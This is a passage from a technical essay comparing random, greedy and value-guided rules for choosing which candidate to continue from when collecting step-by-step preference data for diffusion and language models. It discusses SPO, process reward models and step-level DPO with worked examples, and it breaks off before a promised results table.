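# Random, greedy and value-guided continuation when collecting step-by-step training feedback

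## How step-by-step feedback is collected, and where the choice arises

Many generative models build their output in stages. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. A language model working on a maths problem writes one line after another until it reaches an answer. To improve such a model after its initial training, developers can rate either the final output alone or the intermediate steps. Rating the steps usually involves a loop. The model generates several continuations of a partial output, a scorer rates them, the ratings become training data, and the loop continues from one of those continuations.

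Published methods differ on which proposal to continue from. Some pick one at random, some pick the best-scoring one, and some run a search that weighs how promising a proposal looks against how little the search has explored it. This choice determines which half-finished outputs the scorer rates next, and so what the model can learn from.

### The collection loop

A partly finished output is a *state*, written $s_t$ after $t$ steps, and a *step* is one move from a state to the next. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next states. In the language of reinforcement learning it is a *policy*, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. One turn of the loop runs as follows:

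1. From $s_t$, sample $k$ possible next states $s_{t+1}^1, \ldots, s_{t+1}^k$ from the model. These form the *candidate pool*.
2. Give each candidate a score, $q_i$.
3. Store a training signal, most often a pair made of a better and a worse candidate.
4. Choose the state from which to go on, and return to the first item until the output is complete.

For an image model, the state consists of the text prompt, the position in the denoising schedule and a noisy latent image $x_t$ (a compressed picture with noise in it). The schedule counts down from pure noise at $x_T$ to the clean image at $x_0$. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) denoise the same $x_t$ four times. A preference model that takes the noise level into account scores the four results. The highest and lowest scoring become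 the training pair, and one of the four, drawn at random, becomes the next state. The results differ slightly because the sampler adds fresh noise at every step; without it, all four would be identical. Liang and colleagues therefore excluded flow matching models, a newer family that they treated as deterministic, although *GARDO* (2025) notes that samplers with injected noise work for flow models too.

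For a language model, the state is the problem together with the solution written so far (the *prefix*), and a step is a sentence or a segment of reasoning. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) sample six candidates for the next line of a maths solution. The model that generated them then compares them two at a time, and each candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The best and worst candidates become the training pair, and the solution continues from the best one. If all six tie, the procedure backs up, discarding the previous step and its training pair.

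The two procedures match almost line for line. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2024) draws the same parallel for whole outputs, matching the question to the image prompt, the answer to the finished image, and a pair of ranked answers to a pair of ranked images. The procedures differ at the fourth item, where the image loop continues at random and the maths loop continues greedily.

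### Why rate steps at all

A single label on the finished output is easy to collect, and a program can supply it for maths problems with known answers, but it carries little information. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) contrasts this *outcome supervision* with *process supervision*, in which each step gets a label. Both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but only process labels show where it is. Outcome labels also reward solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

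A label on a whole answer doesn't show where the error is, which does further harm when the label is used directly in training. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) points out that the first error in a long maths solution often comes midway, so a method that pushes the model away from the whole wrong answer also pushes it away from the correct lines at the start. Similarly, earlier preference methods for training image models applied a verdict on two finished images to every intermediate state on both denoising paths, assuming that the path to the better image was better throughout.

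Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions and used them to train a scorer. On recent maths and science exam questions, choosing the scorer's top-rated solution from 100 samples gave a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two scorers' training sets were not comparable, but the step-trained scorer also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical data for both. Earlier work on grade-school maths had found that step and outcome supervision led to similar final performance, so the benefit of step labels probably depends on how long and hard the problems are.

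Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) challenge the need for step labels on theoretical grounds. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, they prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Their method uses regression to fit per-step rewards to the observed totals, and any algorithm that expects step rewards can then use them. They suggest that observed performance gaps between the two forms of supervision come from the algorithms in use. However, the proof requires the data to cover the combinations of state and step that the trained model will go on to produce. Step labels may therefore be more a practical aid than a necessity, while the spread of states in the data matters under either form of supervision.

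### Where the scores come from

A *process reward model* is trained to rate unfinished work. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic form that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the correctness or progress of the latest step. Other process reward models generate a written critique before the number. *MM-PRM* (2025) groups the training labels for such models by source: human annotators, sampled completions, or a tree search over partial solutions.

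Sampled completions, or *rollouts*, need no human judgment of steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, take a partial solution, let a language model finish it $N = 8$ times, and compare each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. Their soft estimate is the fraction that match:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The hard estimate is cruder because it gives the step a 1 if any rollout succeeds. The soft estimate approximates the *value* of the state, meaning the expected final reward when a stated policy continues from it. The policy has to be stated because a stronger model will succeed from more bad beginnings. The soft estimate is also noisy with eight rollouts, with a standard error of about 0.18 if the true success rate is one half.

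A step's value can differ from its correctness, since a valid step may lead nowhere and a wrong one may be corrected later. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's *advantage*, its value minus the value of the state before it, can serve as an optimal step reward, whereas raw values can mislead. Every candidate in a pool starts from the same state, so advantage and value rank them identically, and the two rankings can differ only when comparing steps from different states.

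Step labels have become much cheaper since the human annotation of 2023. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small model to check steps by rewarding only its final verdict on the whole solution. With 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, the model reaches an F1 score of 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) takes step scores from a general-purpose decision model instead of a specially trained scorer. Neither method determines which step the loop should continue from.

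### From scores to training: the step-level preference loss

Some methods feed step scores into reinforcement learning as rewards. Many others turn them into preference pairs and train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for complete answers. The step-level version compares two next states that share a starting point:

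$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,\, s^w,\, s^l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^w\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^w\mid s_t)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^l\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^l\mid s_t)}\right)\right]$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains triples of a state $s_t$, the preferred candidate $s^w$ and the rejected candidate $s^l$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over these triples. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference.

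At the start the two models agree, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on each pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If $\beta = 1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred candidate and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.22. Each update raises the preferred candidate's probability relative to the rejected one's, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

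The scorer and the pairing method determine $s^w$ and $s^l$. The rule for moving on determines only which states $s_t$ are in $\mathcal{D}$ and does not appear inside the brackets.

### Three decisions that one score can blur

A collection loop therefore involves separate decisions about how to score candidates, which candidates to train on, and which state comes next. These are easy to confuse when the same score is used throughout. Zhang and colleagues use the top candidate as both the preferred half of the pair and the next state. Liang and colleagues train on the top candidate without necessarily continuing from it. They also tested the choice of pair alone by keeping random continuation and replacing the best and worst candidates with two drawn at random and ordered by the scorer. The best–worst pairs did slightly better on three of four image-quality measures. *Diffusion Model as a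 Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) also chooses the pair separately, using a threshold for how far apart two candidates must be. A high threshold gives clearer pairs but fewer of them.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that pair choice is a separate question, because it studies complete answers to chat prompts, where there is no next state. The usual method samples several answers and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Raising the number of samples from 5 to as many as 200 with this method brought no steady improvement and often made the trained model worse.

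Xiao and colleagues then sampled 200 answers per prompt, computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores (a different $\sigma$ from the function in the loss), and marked seven positions: the minimum, the maximum, $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, which gave 84 trained models. The best results came from pairing a preferred answer at the maximum or at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with a rejected answer at $\mu - 2\sigma$, rather than at the minimum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, about three points above the usual recipe. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ gave 34.63%. The maximum–minimum pairs produced the lowest training loss of the six pairings whose loss they tracked, which they interpreted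 as a sign of overfitting.

Their practical recipe uses the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer and the best of all samples as the preferred one. The worst of five only loosely approximates $\mu - 2\sigma$, since for normally distributed scores it lies on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Step-level loops with four or six candidates are in the same range, so extreme pairs may not cause problems for them unless the pool is enlarged. In any case, a comparison of continuation rules that also changes the pairs cannot separate the two effects.

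### On-policy candidates and on-policy states

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines preference data as *on-policy* when it comes from the model being trained or a recent checkpoint of it. Data from an older model, another model or a human writer is *off-policy*. Lai and colleagues found the model's own corrected steps more useful for training than steps written by humans or GPT-4. But for whole answers, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that off-policy candidates were more effective early in preference training and on-policy candidates were more effective later.

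In a step-by-step loop, "on-policy" can describe both the candidates and the states they start from. A greedy loop samples every candidate afresh from the current model, so the candidates are on-policy at each state, but the states are not, because a selection procedure picked each step that led there. Picking uniformly at random from the pool keeps the states on-policy, since the picked step is still just a sample from the model. *GPO* (2025) proves that a step-level form of DPO has the same optimum as a kind of advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, assuming that the prefix as well as both continuations come from the reference model.

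### The continuation rules in notation

A *continuation rule* turns a pool and its scores into the next state. *Random continuation* ignores the scores:

$$P(s_{t+1} = s_{t+1}^i) = \frac{1}{k}$$

*Greedy continuation* takes the top candidate, which amounts to best-of-$k$ selection at every step:

$$s_{t+1} = s_{t+1}^{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i q_i$$

A softmax rule connects them through a temperature $\tau > 0$:

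$$P(s_{t+1} = s_{t+1}^i) = \frac{\exp(q_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(q_j/\tau)}$$

As $\tau$ grows, the probabilities approach $1/k$ and the rule becomes random continuation. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 1, unless there is a tie for the top.

*Value-guided continuation* keeps a record of the whole set $\mathcal{T}$ of states it has reached and can still expand, and may return to one that it passed over earlier:

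$$s_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{s\in\mathcal{T}}\left[\hat V(s) + c\, b(n(s))\right]$$

$\hat V(s)$ is the estimated value of a state, and $n(s)$ is the number of visits to it so far. The bonus $b$ decreases as $n(s)$ grows, and $c \ge 0$ sets its weight. Tree search methods use rules like this. The rule reduces to greedy continuation when $c = 0$, the choice is limited to the current pool, and the scores are estimated values.

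### A four-step example

Suppose a model is given this problem: "A 240-litre tank is three-quarters full. A pump removes 15 litres a minute for 8 minutes, and then a fifth of what remains leaks away. How much is left?" A full solution takes four steps: 180 litres at the start, 120 pumped out, 60 remaining, and 48 after the leak. The model offers four candidates for the first step, and eight rollouts are run from each. The table below gives invented success counts for these rollouts, and the other columns show the probability of continuing from each candidate.

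| First step | Rollouts reaching 48 | Random | Softmax, $\tau = 1$ | Softmax, $\tau = 0.25$ | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Three quarters of 240 is 180." | 7 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B: "The pump removes 15 × 8 = 120." | 5 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C: "Three quarters of 240 is 160." | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0 |
| D: "The tank starts with 240 litres." | 1 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0 |

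The hard estimate would give all four candidates a 1, leaving no better and worse candidate to pair. The soft estimate separates them, and best–worst pairing records A as preferred to D whichever continuation rule is used next. A value-guided search might continue from A, then return to B once repeated visits had used up the bonus for A and the states after it.

With four candidates at every step, the full tree contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 states from which the model could draw a pool. One pass through the loop draws pools at four of them. The first state is always the same, and the continuation rule determines the other three. Greedy continuation follows the top candidate each time, while random continuation has a 1 in 64 chance of taking that same path. The loop collects feedback on what the model does after wrongly writing that three quarters of 240 is 160 if it continues from C, but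 not if it continues from A.

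## The case for continuing from a random candidate

Random continuation comes from step-by-step preference optimization (SPO), the image method introduced above. *Step-aware Preference Optimization*, an earlier version of the SPO paper published by Liang, Yuan and colleagues in June 2024, describes the rule and reports a test that changed only the continuation rule. Random continuation improved the model on every measure. Always continuing from the best candidate made the model much worse than it had been before training, and so did always continuing from the worst. A mathematical argument, independent of the test, also supports random continuation: a uniform draw from the pool leaves the model's own distribution of states unchanged.

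### How SPO builds its pairs

Image models tend to settle the layout of a picture in the early denoising steps and the textures in the later ones. Liang and colleagues give the example of two pictures for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". People prefer the one that arranges the animals correctly, although the other has finer background detail and more natural contact between the animals. A method that applies this preference to every step will train the late steps towards the poorer textures.

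SPO evaluates each step separately. It samples four candidates from the same state, pairs the best with the worst, and continues from any of the four at random. It repeats this for 20 denoising steps. Sampling alternates with training, so each round of pairs comes from a recently updated model. Liang and colleagues trained on 4,000 text prompts for about ten passes.

Both halves of each pair therefore have the same parent state. Two earlier methods lacked this property. Diffusion-DPO takes a preferred and a rejected picture and adds noise to each, while D3PO runs two separate denoising chains and compares their results. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, worked out what separate parents do to the training update. A denoising step draws the next state from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$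 and variance $\sigma_t^2$. With a shared parent, the gradient of the step-level preference loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\nabla_\theta^{\top}\mu_\theta(x_t)\,\bigl(x_{t-1}^w - x_{t-1}^l\bigr)\right]$$

where $f_t$ is a positive weight. Training moves the predicted mean away from the rejected candidate and towards the preferred one. If the parents differ but respond to a change in the weights in nearly the same way, the last bracket becomes

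$$\bigl(x_{t-1}^w - x_{t-1}^l\bigr) + \bigl(\mu_\theta(x_t^l) - \mu_\theta(x_t^w)\bigr)$$

and the added term points towards the rejected side. Take a picture with a single number as its state. The preferred chain has a mean of 5 and lands on 5.2; the rejected chain has a mean of 3 and lands on 3.4. The candidates differ by 1.8, the added term is −2, and the sum is −0.2. The update lowers the prediction even though the preferred candidate is the higher one. With a shared parent the two means are equal and cancel.

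However, a loop gets the benefit of a shared parent by continuing from any single candidate. On the project page for *Step-aware Preference Optimization*, Liang and colleagues present the random choice of a single image as the most important part of the method, because it ensures that the next pair shares a parent. That justifies keeping one candidate, but not drawing it at random. Ren and colleagues always continue from the preferred candidate, and in their method a shared parent raised the aesthetic score from 6.40 to 6.69. The case for a random draw therefore has to rest on which states it produces.

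### A scorer for noisy images

Most preference models for pictures learn from clean images and do badly on noisy ones. Liang and colleagues started from PickScore, a model that predicts which of two pictures people will prefer for a given prompt. They added the timestep as an input and trained it further on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated images. For each pair they chose a timestep between 0 and 1000 at random, added the same noise to both pictures and kept the human label. The scorer estimates a clean image from each noisy one and converts it to a vector $f(x_t,t)$, which it compares with a vector $g(c)$ for the prompt $c$. The probability that it gives to the human choice is

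$$\hat p_w = \frac{\exp\left(\lambda\, f(x_t^w,t)\cdot g(c)\right)}{\exp\left(\lambda\, f(x_t^w,t)\cdot g(c)\right) + \exp\left(\lambda\, f(x_t^l,t)\cdot g(c)\right)}$$

with $\lambda$ a scaling constant, and training minimises $-\log \hat p_w$.

This procedure assumes that equal noise doesn't change which of two pictures ranks higher. The scorer had trouble with very noisy images, so Liang and colleagues treated all candidates above timestep 750 as ties. As a result, roughly the first quarter of the denoising run yields no training pairs. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reports a scorer that handles more noise and allows pairs up to timestep 950. The pairs from high noise levels mattered a good deal for training. The cutoff at 750 therefore reflects a limit of SPO's scorer and would apply under any continuation rule.

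For SDXL, a larger image model, candidates one step apart were too similar to make useful pairs. Liang and colleagues therefore let each candidate run for several denoising steps from the shared state before comparing the results and drawing one to continue from. PickScore rose from 22.85 with one inner step to 23.06 with four, then fell to 22.95 with six. The exact settings are a little uncertain because the main SDXL scores match the run with four inner steps, but the configuration file in their released code is named for three inner steps and two candidates.

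### Why a uniform draw leaves the states unchanged

The *roll-in distribution* is the distribution of states at which a loop collects feedback. Under random continuation, it is the same as the distribution of states the model passes through when it generates normally.

To prove this, let $s^1,\ldots,s^k$ be independent samples from the model's next-state distribution $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$. Let $I$ be a number drawn uniformly from 1 to $k$ without regard to the candidates or their scores. For any set $A$ of possible next states,

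$$P(s^I\in A\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(I=i)\,P(s^i\in A\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,\pi(A\mid s)=\pi(A\mid s)$$

The drawn candidate has exactly the distribution of a single ordinary sample. The result extends to whole chains by induction. Write $d_t$ for the distribution of states after $t$ steps. Random continuation and normal generation begin with the same $d_0$, and both follow

$$d_{t+1}(A)=\int \pi(A\mid s)\,d_t(ds)$$

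so they agree at every later step.

The result holds for any pool size $k$. The scorer can rate every candidate, and training can use any of them, as long as the choice of which candidate to continue from doesn't depend on the scores. The candidates don't have to be independent, but each one on its own must follow the model's distribution. The proof also covers the SDXL variant, with several denoising steps counted as one move.

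Suppose a language model makes the same arithmetic slip in 10% of its first lines and gets the rest right. With random continuation, 10% of runs continue from the slip, regardless of the number of candidates. With greedy continuation, a perfect scorer and four candidates, a run continues from the slip only when all four candidates contain it, which happens once in 10,000 runs. But when the trained model works alone, it will have to deal with its own slips at whatever rate it makes them.

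Continuing from a random candidate is equivalent to sampling an ordinary chain with $k-1$ extra siblings at each step for comparison. All $k$ candidates are sampled in the same way, so a randomly chosen one can serve as the chain's next step and the rest as its siblings. The loop therefore gets on-policy states from the candidates it already needs for the pair, without running a separate chain.

### What breaks the equality

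The proof covers the model and sampling settings used to collect the data. If developers collect a large batch of pairs and then train on it for a long time, the later updates use states from an older version of the model. SPO alternates between sampling and training, which keeps this lag short but does not remove it.

Sampling settings matter as well. SPO collects its pairs with 20 denoising steps and fresh noise at each one. A user who generates pictures with a different number of steps, or with no added noise, will take the model through somewhat different states. The same is true of classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making a picture follow its prompt more closely. As Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) set out in *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple*, guidance replaces the model's distribution $p_\theta$ with

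$$\tilde p_\theta(x_t\mid c)\propto p_\theta(x_t)\left(\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid c)}{p_\theta(x_t)}\right)^{\omega}$$

where $\omega$ is the guidance scale. At $\omega=1$ this is the ordinary prompt-conditioned model, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Liang and colleagues used a scale of 5 to collect their data, so their states are on-policy for a model that runs at that scale.

Small changes to the draw can also distort the distribution of states. For example, a programmer might save memory by keeping only the training pair and choosing one of its two candidates at random. This is the same as a uniform draw when there are two candidates, but with four it favours extreme scores. If scores are normally distributed, the chosen states' scores have the correct average but about 1.55 times the variance a uniform draw would give.

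The proof covers the states that the loop visits, but filtering, which is easier to overlook, may keep some of them out of the training data. If the loop discards pairs whose scores are too close, the remaining data over-represent states whose candidates happened to score very differently. SPO's cutoff at timestep 750 is a coarse filter of this kind.

### Changing only the continuation rule

Liang and colleagues tested the rules on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and smaller image model than SDXL. They trained it with SPO under each rule, generated images for 500 validation prompts, and scored the images with four automatic measures. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are models that predict human preferences between images made for a prompt, and the aesthetics score rates visual appeal. In another arm, they compared candidates that had no shared parent and came from separate chains, each started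 from its own noise.

| Continuation rule | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.53 | 23.79 | −0.16 | 5.365 |
| Separate chains, no shared parent | 20.63 | 24.37 | −0.03 | 5.438 |
| Always the best candidate | 17.87 | 11.31 | −2.27 | 3.963 |
| Always the worst candidate | 19.36 | 18.63 | −1.37 | 5.338 |
| Random candidate | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.17 | 5.887 |

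Compared with the untrained model, random continuation raised HPSv2 by 2.66 points and greedy continuation lowered it by 12.48. The choice of training pair mattered far less than the choice of continuation. Replacing best–worst pairs with random ones lowered PickScore by 0.22, while switching from random to greedy continuation lowered it by 3.56.

With random continuation, SPO also beat three earlier methods on all four measures. The highest PickScore among the earlier methods was 21.06, from the reinforcement learning method DDPO. On SDXL, ten people compared images side by side and generally preferred SPO's to Diffusion-DPO's. This human comparison supports SPO as a whole, but it did not include a greedy version, so the evidence about the continuation rule comes only from automatic measures.

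### Does bias towards good or bad states explain the failures?

Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the two rules that did worse than random selection bias training towards intermediate images that are unusually good or unusually bad. They also hypothesize that random selection makes the trajectories in the data more varied.

The results fit the bias explanation. Of the three rules that keep a shared parent, only random continuation preserves the model's own distribution of states, and only random continuation helped. If greedy continuation had failed merely because good states offer little to learn from, the always-worst rule, which leads to bad states, should have done better than random continuation, but it did worse than no training at all.

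But bias alone doesn't explain why continuing from the best candidate did more harm than continuing from the worst. It did so on all four measures, and by a wide margin on aesthetics, where the always-worst model almost matched the untrained one. It is also unclear why training on states a model will seldom encounter made it much worse, when it might be expected to help only a little.

Bad labels could account for the harm that remains unexplained. Two other runs, both with random continuation, show that bad labels can push a model below its starting point. When Liang and colleagues raised the timestep cutoff from 750 to 1000, which admitted pairs from the noisiest states, the trained model scored below the untrained one on all four measures. When they used the original PickScore without adapting it to noise, the trained model scored below the untrained one on three. Always continuing from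 the highest-scoring candidate may similarly lead to states that the scorer overrates, where its labels are also least reliable. That would explain why the always-best rule did the most harm, though the experiment did not check the scorer's accuracy on those states.

A uniform draw produces the same distribution of states as ordinary generation, so it can avoid the narrowing that selection would cause but cannot make trajectories more varied than ordinary generation does. The arm with separate chains also used ordinary samples from the model, and its several chains per prompt gave it plenty of varied states, yet it did only slightly better than no training. The shared parent is a better explanation than variety for the gap between that arm and random continuation.

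### How much weight the test can bear

The other experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 give an idea of how sensitive SPO is to its settings. All of them use random continuation.

| Change from the standard setting | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cutoff 750, four candidates, best–worst pair) | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.17 | 5.887 |
| Cutoff 250 | 20.61 | 23.34 | −0.18 | 5.413 |
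| Cutoff 500 | 20.69 | 25.67 | 0.08 | 5.399 |
| Cutoff 1000 | 19.77 | 22.72 | −0.45 | 5.111 |
| Two candidates | 21.37 | 26.56 | 0.32 | 5.714 |
| Eight candidates | 21.19 | 27.62 | 0.42 | 5.605 |
| Random training pair | 21.21 | 26.51 | 0.17 | 5.796 |
| PickScore not adapted to noise | 20.28 | 23.09 | −0.30 | 5.410 |

The cutoff strongly affects the results, and 750 worked best under random continuation. The paper gives no sign that Liang and colleagues tuned the cutoff, learning rate or training length for the greedy arm, which might need a lower cutoff, a smaller pool or fewer updates. Tuning could have narrowed the gap, although no other HPSv2 score in the table is nearly as low as the greedy arm's 11.31.

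Eight candidates gave the best HPSv2 and ImageReward scores but the worst PickScore and aesthetic scores of the three pool sizes. Liang and colleagues think the worst of many candidates is poorer than what the model usually produces, so pushing away from it teaches the model less. Their experiment isolates the effect of pool size on the pairs because random continuation leaves the roll-in distribution unchanged. In a greedy loop, a larger pool would also strengthen the selection of states, mixing the two effects.

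Each result is a single figure, with no measure of spread between runs. ImageReward goes from 0.32 to 0.17 to 0.42 as the pool grows from two to four to eight, which may partly be noise. A difference of that size between two rules would mean little, but the greedy arm scored 2.4 points lower than the random one.

The measures are also not independent of the training. SPO's scorer began as PickScore, and HPSv2 and ImageReward are also models of human preference, so SPO's gains may look larger on these measures than they would to people. This overlap doesn't explain why the greedy rule did worse, since it used the same scorer and would have had the same advantage. The greedy rule also did badly on aesthetics, a measure less closely related to the scorer.

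A more serious limitation is that the test covers one base model and one training recipe. *A Gradient Guidance Perspective on Stepwise Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (Tee, Yoon et al., 2025) found that SPO gives too little weight to the later denoising steps and that its gradient estimates are noisy. Every arm of the test had these weaknesses, but they may have hurt some arms more than others.

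With TailorPO, Ren and colleagues showed that always continuing from the preferred candidate doesn't have to lead to collapse. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with two candidates per pool and training at five of the 20 denoising steps. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, TailorPO reached an aesthetics score of 6.05, compared with 5.89 for SPO, and an ImageReward of 0.38, compared with 0.17. The rule can therefore improve the same base model that it ruined in the SPO experiments. However, these figures don't show that greedy continuation is better, because Ren and colleagues used different scorers and trained TailorPO directly on the measures they used to evaluate it. TailorPO's selection is also milder. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two candidates is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for the best of four.

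## The case for continuing from the best candidate

Several step-by-step training methods for language models continue from a high-scoring candidate. The main argument for this is that comparing candidates is useful only if some are more likely to succeed than others, and after a serious mistake they may all be equally hopeless. Supporters add that a greedy loop also produces good complete solutions, and that it suits systems that will also select steps when people use them. Greedy continuation ruined the image model in Liang and colleagues' test, but nobody appears to have published the same test on a language model.

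### Dead prefixes

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on process reward models, puts the argument in logical terms. A step is wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. Later steps inherit the error, so it is unclear whether any of them is correct by itself. The paper therefore labels whole prefixes and counts any extension of an erroneous prefix as erroneous. A scorer that followed this definition strictly would give every candidate after the first error the same label, so there would be no correct and incorrect candidates to pair.

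Some datasets avoid the problem by never continuing from an error. In *ToolComp* (2025), human annotators check each step of a model that uses tools and must correct any wrong step before the model continues. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) automates this for planning problems. It scores random actions at each state and keeps even the bad ones as training examples, but always takes the optimal action to reach the next state.

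When the scores come from rollouts, the problem is statistical. Suppose a prefix has a 2% chance of leading to the right answer. The probability that eight rollouts all fail is

$$0.98^8 \approx 0.85$$

If a pool contains four such candidates, there is a 52% chance that all 32 rollouts fail and the pool yields no pair. If one rollout succeeds, the loop may store a pair, but its order is random because the candidates are equally good.

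Real differences between candidates also get lost. With eight rollouts each, two candidates with success rates of 4% and 1% are ranked correctly 26% of the time, ranked wrongly 6% of the time, and tied otherwise. Candidates with rates of 60% and 15% also differ by a factor of four, but eight rollouts each rank them correctly 96% of the time. The loop would need 149 rollouts from the 2% prefix to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. The same computation therefore gives much more information from a state where success is reasonably likely.

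Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, provide some evidence that such prefixes occur in practice. They took failed answers by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the examples they present, the success rate was high for the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The part before the drop can still be valuable. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) restarted a model from the correct openings of its failed answers and reached solutions that ordinary sampling had missed.

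But a prefix that one policy cannot recover from may be recoverable for another. Jeon and colleagues found that the model recovered much more often from the same truncated prefixes when a short instruction followed in a new user message. A model that learns to notice its own errors might also recover from prefixes that were once hopeless, but it could not learn this from data that leave them out.

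A model can also recover from a wrong prefix. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts training from the openings of failed answers, on problems that the model nearly always solves. One version picks openings from which the model succeeds about half the time, so that both outcomes are common. This helps because rollouts that all succeed are as uninformative as rollouts that all fail, and from a prefix with a 98% chance of success, eight rollouts all succeed 85% of the time. On an easy problem, greedy continuation can therefore lead to states where every candidate works and comparing them provides no useful feedback.

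It is also unclear how often a random path would reach a dead prefix. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) found that 6.0–11.5% of candidates fell in the low-value tail, depending on the model. If that rate held independently at every step, a random five-step path would include at least one such candidate 27–46% of the time. The paper also found that 16 rollouts per state could resolve only 2.3–24.0% of the differences in value between adjacent states, so rollouts are evidently too noisy for many comparisons even when the prefix is sound.

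### Good solutions and systems that select steps

Greedy continuation can also find correct solutions. Suppose a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. A single ordinary sample is then fully correct 24% of the time. With four candidates per step and a perfect scorer, greedy continuation fails only if all four candidates at some step are wrong, so it produces a fully correct solution 97% of the time. Developers can then train the model to imitate that solution. This matters most on hard problems, where ordinary sampling may produce few correct solutions or none.

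Some deployed systems generate several candidates for each step of an answer, score them and keep the best. They rarely continue from a step that the scorer rates poorly. Greedy collection with the same scorer and pool size therefore gathers feedback at the states the system will reach, while random continuation collects some of it at states the system would avoid.

### Keeping several paths and labelling them afterwards

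Tree-of-thought prompting makes a language model propose several next steps, rate them and pursue only the promising ones. This improves accuracy but takes a long time. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Preference Optimization*, use the search only to produce training data, so that the trained model can answer in a single pass. Their method (CPO) works as follows:

1. Sample ten candidate steps from each state.
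2. Ask the same model whether each candidate is likely to help answer the question. "Likely" counts as 10 and "impossible" as 1, and the score is an average over repeated ratings.
3. Keep the five best candidates and extend them.
4. When the search reaches an answer, mark every step on the selected path as preferred and pair it with the other candidates that came from the same state.

This rule is looser than greedy continuation because it keeps five states at each stage. The scores determine which states are kept, but the selected finished path determines the pairs, so a step can be preferred in a pair even if a discarded sibling scored higher. Only states on that path contribute pairs.

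Zhang, Du and colleagues tested CPO on seven datasets of question answering, fact checking and arithmetic, where it raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average over the untrained models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for two alternatives to CPO: running the full search for every question, and training the model to imitate the selected paths without using the rejected steps.

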